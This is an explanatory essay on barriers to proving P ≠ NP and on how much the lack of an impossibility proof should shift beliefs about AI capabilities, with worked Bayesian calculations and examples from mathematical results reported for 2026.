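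It is easy to prove that hard functions exist. There are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits and far fewer small circuits, so nearly all of these functions need about $2^n/n$ gates, as Claude Shannon showed in 1949. For 1,000 bits, that is about $10^{298}$ gates. But counting doesn't identify any particular hard function, and P versus NP is about particular functions. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set the record for the largest lower bound on a specific function when they proved that one needs at least about $3.1n$ gates, or 3,100 for 1,000 bits.

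Researchers have also proved that whole families of methods cannot settle P versus NP. They call these results barriers, and the three best known are relativization, algebrization and natural proofs.

### Programs as black boxes

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. A proof relativizes if it still works when every program it mentions can use the same oracle. Turing's proof about the halting problem relativizes because its program D uses the tester in a way that doesn't depend on how the tester works. D still does the opposite of what the tester predicts when both have the oracle. The 1965 proof that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P is also a diagonal argument that relativizes.

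In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described an oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

- The oracle that makes them equal answers any question that a program could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. Trying every candidate solution takes a very long time but little memory, because a program can reuse the same space for each candidate. With this oracle, a program can simply ask whether a solution exists.
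- The oracle that makes them different has a secret list, with at most one string of each length, and reveals only whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains a string of 100 bits. Anyone who has the string can confirm it with one query, but a program without it may need $2^{100}$ queries.

No relativizing proof can show that P ≠ NP, because the same proof would also have to work with an oracle that makes P and NP equal. A relativizing proof that P = NP is also impossible, because a different oracle makes them unequal.

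An oracle result of this kind doesn't show which answer is true without the oracle. For example, complexity theorists have proved that an efficient checker, by questioning an all-powerful but untrusted prover, can verify anything a quantum computer can efficiently solve. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that Bouland and colleagues have constructed an oracle that makes this statement false. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's proof does not relativize.

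### Turning logic into arithmetic

That proof uses the internal details of the computation and replaces its logic with arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes $xy$, "not x" becomes $1 - x$, and "x or y" becomes $x + y - xy$. The resulting polynomials also have values when $x$ and $y$ are other numbers, such as 2 or 7, and the checker uses those values to catch a lying prover. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at most at 10 points, so if the prover lies about such a polynomial, a check at a number picked at random from a million will almost certainly expose the lie.

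This method gets past relativization because an oracle has no formula to convert. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found that the method is still not enough for P versus NP. They gave programs an oracle along with a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to other numbers. The arithmetic proofs generally still work in this setting, so Aaronson and Wigderson say that these proofs "algebrize". But some of these extended oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different, so a proof that algebrizes can't settle the question either.

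### How good ciphers block a method of proof

Many researchers turned from oracles to circuits, where they could study every gate. One proof from the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity works by fixing most of the circuit's inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, which makes its output 0 whatever its other inputs are. After a few rounds, the circuit gives a constant answer even though some inputs are still free. Parity never becomes constant while an input is free, because changing that input changes the answer.

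The proof relies on a property that parity has and AC⁰ functions lack, namely that the function does not become constant when most of its inputs are fixed. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that the known lower bounds for general types of circuit nearly all used a property with three features:

- No function that the small circuits can compute has the property.
- A large share of all functions have it. If coin flips determine a function's values, the function almost certainly has the property in the parity proof.
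- A program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's complete table of values. With 20 inputs, the table has about a million entries. Each input can be 0, 1 or free, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations to check.

Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural and showed that they conflict with the existence of good ciphers. A small circuit with the secret key built in can compute a pseudorandom function, but no efficient test can tell the function's outputs from random ones. If someone had a natural proof that some problem in NP has no small circuits, a codebreaker could write out the table of an unknown function and test it for the property used in the proof. A random table would often have the property, but the pseudorandom function's table never would, because a small circuit computes that function, so the test would break the cipher.

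The codebreaker can write out the table because the function's input can be much shorter than its key. With a 20-bit input and a 256-bit key, the codebreaker examines a table of about a million entries instead of trying $2^{256}$ keys.

The usual plan for proving P ≠ NP is to show that some problem in NP needs large circuits. No natural proof can show this if there are ciphers that take time exponential in some power of the key's length to break. Such ciphers can exist only if P ≠ NP, since they could be broken quickly if P equaled NP. Their existence would therefore imply that P ≠ NP but rule out a natural proof of it by the usual plan.

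The same barrier affects the theory of transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that fixing inputs at random does not work against symmetric functions such as majority. Fixing half of a majority gate's inputs at random splits them about evenly between 0 and 1, so the free inputs usually still decide the result. Cryptographers have also designed functions in TC⁰ that are pseudorandom if factoring large numbers is hard enough, so a natural proof probably can't separate TC⁰ from P.

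A diagonal argument constructs one special function instead of using a property that many functions share, so it is not a natural proof. Aaronson suggests that the 2026 lower bound on the permanent gets past the natural proofs barrier this way. A diagonal argument alone usually relativizes, but in 2010 Ryan Williams combined one with an analysis of circuits to prove a lower bound that avoids all three barriers. His bound applies to circuits only somewhat stronger than AC⁰, and the problems it shows to be hard for them may be far harder than those in NP.

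### What was still open in December 2026

PSPACE is the class of problems that programs can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a solution may take exponential time.

| Question | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is P equal to NP? | Open |
| Can a program count the solutions to any NP problem in polynomial time? | Open |
| Is P equal to PSPACE? | Open |
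| Is PSPACE equal to NEXP? | Open, though complexity theorists expect not |
| Is TC⁰ equal to P? | Open |
| Can programs with very little memory solve more problems if they can flip coins? | No, as an OpenAI model proved in 2026 |
| Can programs solve more problems in exponential time than in polynomial time? | Yes, proved in 1965 |

P is known to differ from NEXP, and PSPACE lies between them, so PSPACE must differ from at least one of the two. Nobody has proved which.

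On 3 December 2026, Fortnow's post and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described P versus NP as open. Much weaker statements also remain unproven. In June, Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that anyone attempting P versus NP should first show that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that they would fail at that too.

Because of this difficulty, researchers have long relied on unproved hardness assumptions. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) gives as examples the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximately solve certain puzzles, and the strong exponential-time hypothesis. In October 2026, AI models proved the conjecture and refuted the hypothesis.

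Experts disagree about when a proof of P ≠ NP might come. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because there is no good approach. A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually proved it. Aaronson wrote in November, just after OpenAI proved its lower bound on matrix multiplication, that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". He had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

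That bound applies to circuits that only do arithmetic, as does the one on the permanent. Computational Complexity explains that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. A program can test whether an arithmetic circuit that computes a polynomial of moderate degree always gives zero by evaluating it at a few random numbers, but testing whether a circuit with just two layers of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1 is NP-hard. The November results show that AI can find lower bounds that experts thought were out of reach, but Fortnow is right that they don't provide a method for unrestricted programs. How soon someone will find one is much harder to judge.

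A proof that no one has found yet may also be short. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a pattern in number theory, do not exist. Mathematicians had worked on the question for decades. Ben Green of Oxford then cut the proof to five pages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

### Where proofs come more easily

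Information theory has had exact limits since 1948, when Shannon worked out how much a noisy channel can carry. Suppose a channel flips each bit with a probability of 10%. Out of 1,000 transmitted bits, about 100 arrive flipped, and there are roughly $2^{469}$ likely patterns of flips. Each message can therefore arrive as any of about $2^{469}$ different strings. To be reliable, a receiver must assign nearly all of those strings to that message and no other. There are only $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so there is room for at most about

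$$\frac{2^{1000}}{2^{469}} = 2^{531}$$

messages. No code can reliably send much more than 531 bits of information in 1,000 bits of transmission over this channel.

The proof holds for any receiver, however clever, because it relies only on counting strings, and every receiver assigns each string it might get to one message. The lower bounds on sample complexity are similar, because it doesn't matter how a learner works if its examples don't contain the answer.

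This method can't show that 3-SAT is hard, because the formula contains all the information needed to determine the answer. The only constraint is time, and the time a program needs depends on how it works.

### Failures that no theorem explains

Shannon also proved that codes can come arbitrarily close to his limit, but engineers had no practical codes close to it until the 1990s. Before then, they lacked good designs and cheap enough computing, though no theorem ruled such codes out.

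Most engineering failures are of this sort. A theorem about what is affordable would have to include prices among its assumptions, and prices change. A theorem also doesn't usually explain why a particular system fails. OpenAI's models solved 372 major open problems in the collection released in October 2026, but Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that this was under 10% of the problems they were given. Nobody has proved that the models could not solve the others.

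An algorithm can also exist without being useful. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic announced one in late November that could break an encryption method that is not widely used, if it ran on a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer, in the 1830s. He had trouble getting money and precisely made parts, and died in 1871 without completing it. Such a machine was possible, so no one could have proved otherwise, but engineers didn't finish building one until the 1940s.

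## How much the absence of a proof should change a belief

Nobody has proved that a machine cannot write a great novel or run a company. Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty impossibility results and conjectures that bear on AI, and none proves that there is a job people do that machines can't. Optimists sometimes treat the lack of a proof as a sign that the capability is coming, while sceptics reply that it is not evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, shows how much the missing proof should count.

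### The calculation

Let $p$ be the probability that someone would have found a proof by now if the capability were impossible. If it is impossible, the chance that there is still no proof is $1-p$. If it is possible, the chance is 1, because nobody can validly prove a false statement. Someone who started with a belief $b$ in impossibility should now have the belief

$$b' = \frac{b(1-p)}{b(1-p) + (1-b)}.$$

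If the belief starts at 50%, a $p$ of 5% lowers it only to 0.475/0.975, or 48.7%, while a $p$ of 90% lowers it to 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%.

| Belief in impossibility beforehand | After no proof, $p$ = 5% | After no proof, $p$ = 50% | After no proof, $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 81.8% | 47.4% |

A missing proof therefore counts at least a little against impossibility unless $p$ is zero. When $p$ is small, the belief barely changes, so it still depends almost entirely on the reasons someone had for it at the start.

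The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar comparison in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, then searching and failing to find one is evidence that they don't. But fossils form so rarely that the search would probably fail even if the ancestor existed, so the failure is very weak evidence. Sober also discusses Arthur Eddington's example of a wide-meshed fishing net. A catch without small fish is no evidence of whether the water contains any, because the net would have let them through.

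Some methods of proof cannot prove certain statements even if those statements are true. For example, no relativizing proof can show that P ≠ NP, so the lack of such a proof after decades is no evidence that P = NP.

### What makes a proof likely to turn up

Thirty-one dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. Each domino covers a black square and a white one, but the missing corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color remain and 30 of the other. If a thousand students work on a puzzle like this for a week, one of them will almost certainly find a proof of impossibility if there is one, because the question is exact, many able people are looking, and the proof takes two sentences. If they find no proof, a covering probably exists.

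For an AI capability, $p$ is roughly the product of three probabilities: that someone has stated the claim precisely, that the precise claim has a proof short enough to find, and that the people looking would have found it. With generous values of 10%, 30% and 50%, $p$ is 1.5%, so the absence of a proof lowers a 50% belief in the claim to 49.6%. For running a company or writing a great novel, the first probability alone keeps $p$ close to zero, because nobody has defined these tasks precisely enough to start a proof.

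The number of people who have tried can also mislead. Fifty independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, give a $p$ of 87%. If all fifty people try the same idea and give up at the same point, $p$ stays close to 4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom suspects something like this happened with the problem, which an OpenAI model solved in under an hour. The main ideas went back at least to a 1983 paper. Bloom thinks a person would have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and moved on, whereas the model kept trying small variations.

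### When there is no working example either

The same reasoning applies to a missing proof of possibility. For most AI capabilities, such a proof would be a working system. Let $q$ be the probability that someone would have produced one by now if the capability were possible. When there is neither a proof of impossibility nor a working example, the odds of impossibility are the earlier odds multiplied by

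$$\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Let $p$ be the chance that a proof of impossibility would have been found by now if the capability were impossible, and $q$ the chance that an example would have been found by now if it were possible. If neither has been found, and $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 60%, even odds become 2.4 to 1 in favor of impossibility, a probability of about 70%. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the odds don't change, however long the question has been open. An argument that cites only the missing proof, or only the missing example, leaves out half of the evidence.

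Like $p$, $q$ can be small for mundane reasons. Babbage's failure to finish the Analytical Engine was weak evidence that general-purpose computers were impossible, because hardly anyone else had the means to try.

### Two questions from 1979

Two mathematical questions that had been open for 47 years were settled within about a day of each other in November 2026, with opposite answers. Both were precisely stated and many able people had worked on them, so they are a good test of what can be learned from the long absence of a proof.

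One of them concerned linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are straight-line formulas. Suppose a bakery earns \$3 on each loaf and \$5 on each cake. Its oven holds 100 items, and it has 180 units of labor. A loaf takes one unit and a cake takes three. With $x$ loaves and $y$ cakes, the bakery must maximize $3x + 5y$ while keeping $x + y \leq 100$ and $x + 3y \leq 180$. The possible plans form a four-sided figure, and some corner of it is always a best plan. The best corner here is 60 loaves and 40 cakes, which earns \$380. Real problems can have millions of variables, and the figure then has far too many corners to check.

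In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every such problem in polynomial time. But the number of arithmetic steps it takes grows with the number of digits in the prices and limits. Halving an interval to locate a point has the same drawback, since six decimal places take about 20 halvings and sixty take about 200. Gaussian elimination doesn't, because it solves a set of equations in the same number of additions and multiplications however long the numbers are. An algorithm is called strongly polynomial if, however long the numbers are, it takes no more arithmetic steps than a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints. Nobody knew whether linear programming had such an algorithm, and Steve Smale put the question ninth on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

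OpenAI's *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, dated November 24, 2026, gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The simplex method solves the same problems by walking from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture said that any two corners are connected by a walk whose length is at most polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. Kalai led an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to settle it. A second OpenAI paper of the same date, *Superpolynomial graph diameter of simple polytopes*, disproves the conjecture, so no version of the simplex method that stays on the edges can run in polynomial time in the worst case. Kalai (2026) describes both results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

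In this case, one method cannot reach a goal that another can. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, adds that the smallest counterexample has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and that simplex programs used in practice depart from the idealized walk. They often change the limits slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time.

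The other question was whether two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are the same. VP contains families of polynomials that small algebraic circuits can compute. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over every way of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1. With 100 extra variables, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, and the question is whether a small circuit can always compute such a sum.

The permanent is the standard example of a polynomial in VNP. Suppose a table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. For 20 workers and 20 jobs, computing it directly from the definition means adding about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP differ. He also showed that they differ if and only if no small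 circuits compute the permanent, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

Anthropic's 70-page *VP ≠ VNP over every field* proved the conjecture on November 23, 2026, as Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports. OpenAI released its own proof within about four hours, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. OpenAI's lower bound is the stronger of the two. As *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) states it, an $m \times m$ permanent needs at least

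$$\exp\!\left(c\,\frac{(\log m)^2}{(\log\log m)^2}\right)$$

operations for some constant $c > 0$. The same bound holds for a related polynomial that describes round trips through a network, and this one covers arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 as well.

In October 2026, someone could have argued that a fast algorithm for linear programming and small circuits for the permanent were both achievable, because 47 years had passed without a proof of impossibility, or that both were impossible, because 47 years had passed without a working method. Either argument would have been right about one of the two goals.

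The details of each problem gave better evidence than the lack of a proof. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* proved that short routes exist between the corners of a polyhedron if the routes may also leave the edges and follow certain other directions. An algorithm that found such routes would have settled Smale's question, so the result was a reason to lean toward possibility. For the permanent, most experts already expected impossibility, and they were right not to let the long wait change their minds much. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had laid out a program for a proof based on algebraic geometry, and progress on it was slow. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of that geometry. An expert who judged $p$ by the difficulty of Mulmuley and Sohoni's approach could not have known that a different one would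 work.

We can't estimate $p$ from these two cases, because they are famous for how long they took. When someone settles a question in a week, there is no long absence of a proof to interpret.

### What a long failure to find a method is worth

A list that someone drew up in advance makes a fairer test. About two years before the results of 2026, Bill Gasarch drafted a post, eventually published on the blog Computational Complexity, on why he believed that three problems had no algorithms faster than the known ones: 3SUM, 3-SAT and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. One of his reasons was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The standard method for the shortest-route problem takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points, and Gasarch expected that nobody would ever lower the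 exponent.

All three beliefs turned out to be false in October 2026. Gasarch counts a fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, as his one success, because OpenAI proved it. But two of the three false beliefs were only narrowly wrong. Anthropic's algorithm for shortest routes has an exponent of 2.9995, and the exponent for 3SUM is similarly close to the old value. Gasarch suggests replacing the refuted conjectures with weaker ones, such as that no algorithm for shortest routes has an exponent below 2.5. A long failure to find any improvement was weak evidence that none existed, because a tiny improvement may need a very elaborate algorithm, but it is still some evidence against a large improvement.

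The traveling salesman problem shows the same pattern. In the version where a detour is never shorter than the direct road, an efficient algorithm from 1976 finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some researchers tried to prove that 1.5 was the best possible ratio. Gasarch recounts in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) that three researchers lowered the ratio by $1/10^{36}$ in 2020.

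P ≠ NP has better support than the refuted conjectures had. Only about 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to 3SUM, but tens of thousands are equivalent to 3-SAT, and people in many fields have looked for fast ways to solve them. This search has been much wider and more varied, which makes $q$ higher.

Cryptographers depend on this kind of inference, because they usually trust a scheme when experts have attacked it and failed. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. If the reviewers had a 50% chance of finding a serious weakness that existed, their failure should have lowered an even-odds belief in such a weakness to 33%. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength, in 60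 hours and for about \$100,000. If a scheme should take $2^{128}$ steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to $2^{64}$ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The scheme had not yet gone into use, so the review process worked in the end. But the two years in which human reviewers found nothing reflected their own abilities, and their $q$ did not apply to a different kind of searcher.

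### A proof that covered less than physicists thought

So far the calculation has assumed that nobody accepts a proof that something possible is impossible. People do accept such proofs, usually because a sound theorem has an assumption that doesn't hold where they apply it. The best-known case is from quantum mechanics, which generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped to find "hidden variables", further facts about a particle that would determine every result. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no such variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

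His argument is simple for the spin of an electron. Measuring the spin along either of two perpendicular directions, $x$ and $y$, gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity "$x$-spin plus $y$-spin", which can be measured with the magnet at an angle halfway between the two directions. The result is always $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. In quantum mechanics, the average of this sum equals the sum of the two averages. Von Neumann assumed that this rule also holds for a particle whose hidden variables fix every result. The average for such a particle is the result itself, so $\pm\sqrt2$ would have to equal the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, which can only be −2, 0 or 2.

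In 1966 John Bell identified the error in the proof. The rule about sums holds for averages over many particles, but it need not hold for each particle, because the three quantities require different magnet settings and nobody can measure them together. Bell constructed a hidden-variable model that gives the right statistics for a single spin. David Bohm had already published a hidden-variable theory for moving particles in 1952, which von Neumann's theorem supposedly excluded. The philosopher Grete Hermann had raised the same objection as Bell in 1935, but few physicists noticed. Some later scholars, including Jeffrey Bub, argue that von Neumann had claimed less than his readers believed.

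An accepted proof is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of impossibility. Suppose there is a 30% chance that experts would have accepted such a proof by now if the thing is impossible, and a 3% chance if it is possible. An accepted proof then raises even odds of impossibility to 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. A proof checker would not have helped with von Neumann's argument, because every step follows from his assumptions and the fault was in the physics.

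### Whatever the laws of nature permit

Some optimists don't rely on a missing proof. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit, if they create the right knowledge. Suppose that no law forbade some change to the physical world, yet people could never bring it about, whatever they knew. Their failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that laws of nature explain all such regularities, so some law would forbid the change, which contradicts the starting assumption.

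Even a reader who accepts this argument can't use it to infer a capability from a missing proof. Deutsch assumes that no law forbids the change, but a missing proof shows only that nobody has proved that one does. On November 22, 2026, there was no proof that small circuits can't compute the permanent, but it was already true that they couldn't.

For human-level AI, Deutsch also argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including the brain. This argument rests on a claim about physics rather than on the absence of a proof, and it is much the stronger of his two. But it doesn't establish when human-level AI could be built or how much it would cost. Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" is aimed at this gap. Deutsch would probably partly agree. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he insisted that physics allows artificial general intelligence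 but wrote that the field had made no progress toward it in six decades because nobody understood how people create explanations.

The absence of an impossibility proof is weakest as evidence when a claim has a deadline. For example, if no AI system runs a large company at a profit by 2030, the reason will most likely be cost, law, customers or engineering, which mathematicians would not have proved in advance. If the chance $p$ that a false claim of this kind would have been disproved is 0.1%, the absence of a proof lowers a 50% belief that the claim is false to 49.97%. Forecasting such claims requires looking at trends, prices and trials.

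### Whether AI systems that search for proofs raise $p$

AI systems can clearly prove new results in precisely stated mathematics. Gasarch's *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) discusses how many colors are needed to color every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Seven are enough, and for almost 70 years nobody could rule out four. Aubrey de Grey did so in 2018 with a network of 1,581 points. An OpenAI model has now shown that five are not enough either. Its approach concerns colorings of the whole plane, whereas Gasarch had assumed that it searched for a bigger network.

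Gasarch has also shortened how long he would wait before drawing a conclusion. In October 2026, after OpenAI lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25, he wrote half-jokingly that he would believe this value was optimal if nobody improved it within 23 days. He was thinking only about $q$. A month later, after OpenAI had proved the value optimal for arithmetic circuits, he admitted on Computational Complexity that the possibility of such a proof had never occurred to him.

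Experts have been poor at estimating how fast $p$ is rising. In January 2026 Gasarch expected the Unique Games Conjecture to stay open for another 10 to 20 years. Lance Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he could not imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years, and that he has given up predicting what they will prove next.

Fortnow makes an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs techniques that AI won't come up with alone. On the blog Computational Complexity, he compares language models working on it to many cavemen cooperating to reach the moon. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people would fail for centuries too. The objection holds if that research tries new approaches, but if the systems mostly repeat variations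 on known methods, their attempts are not independent, and a million of them may add little to $p$.

The models' success rate gives a rough idea of how much a failed attempt should change a belief. OpenAI's model, for example, solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If a model has a 10% chance of proving an impossibility that is true, its failure lowers a 50% belief in that impossibility to 47.4%. The chance is presumably lower for the hardest questions, so failure on them should change the belief less. Outsiders can make this calculation only if companies report which problems their models attempted, because a list of successes doesn't show whether a model failed on a problem or never tried it.

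Faster search also raises $q$, as HAWK showed. If a model is equally good at finding proofs and counterexamples, its failure to find either doesn't change the odds and suggests only that the question is hard.

For capabilities such as running a company, $p$ stays low because a proof-searching system can't do much until someone states the claim precisely. But $q$ rises, because every more capable AI system is also a new attempt at a working example. Suppose $p$ is 1% and we start with a 50% chance that the task is impossible. If nobody has found a proof or a working system, that chance rises to 55% when $q$ is 20%, and to 83% when $q$ is 80%. So as AI improves, continued failure at a task will become stronger evidence that the task is impossible, even if nobody ever proves it.
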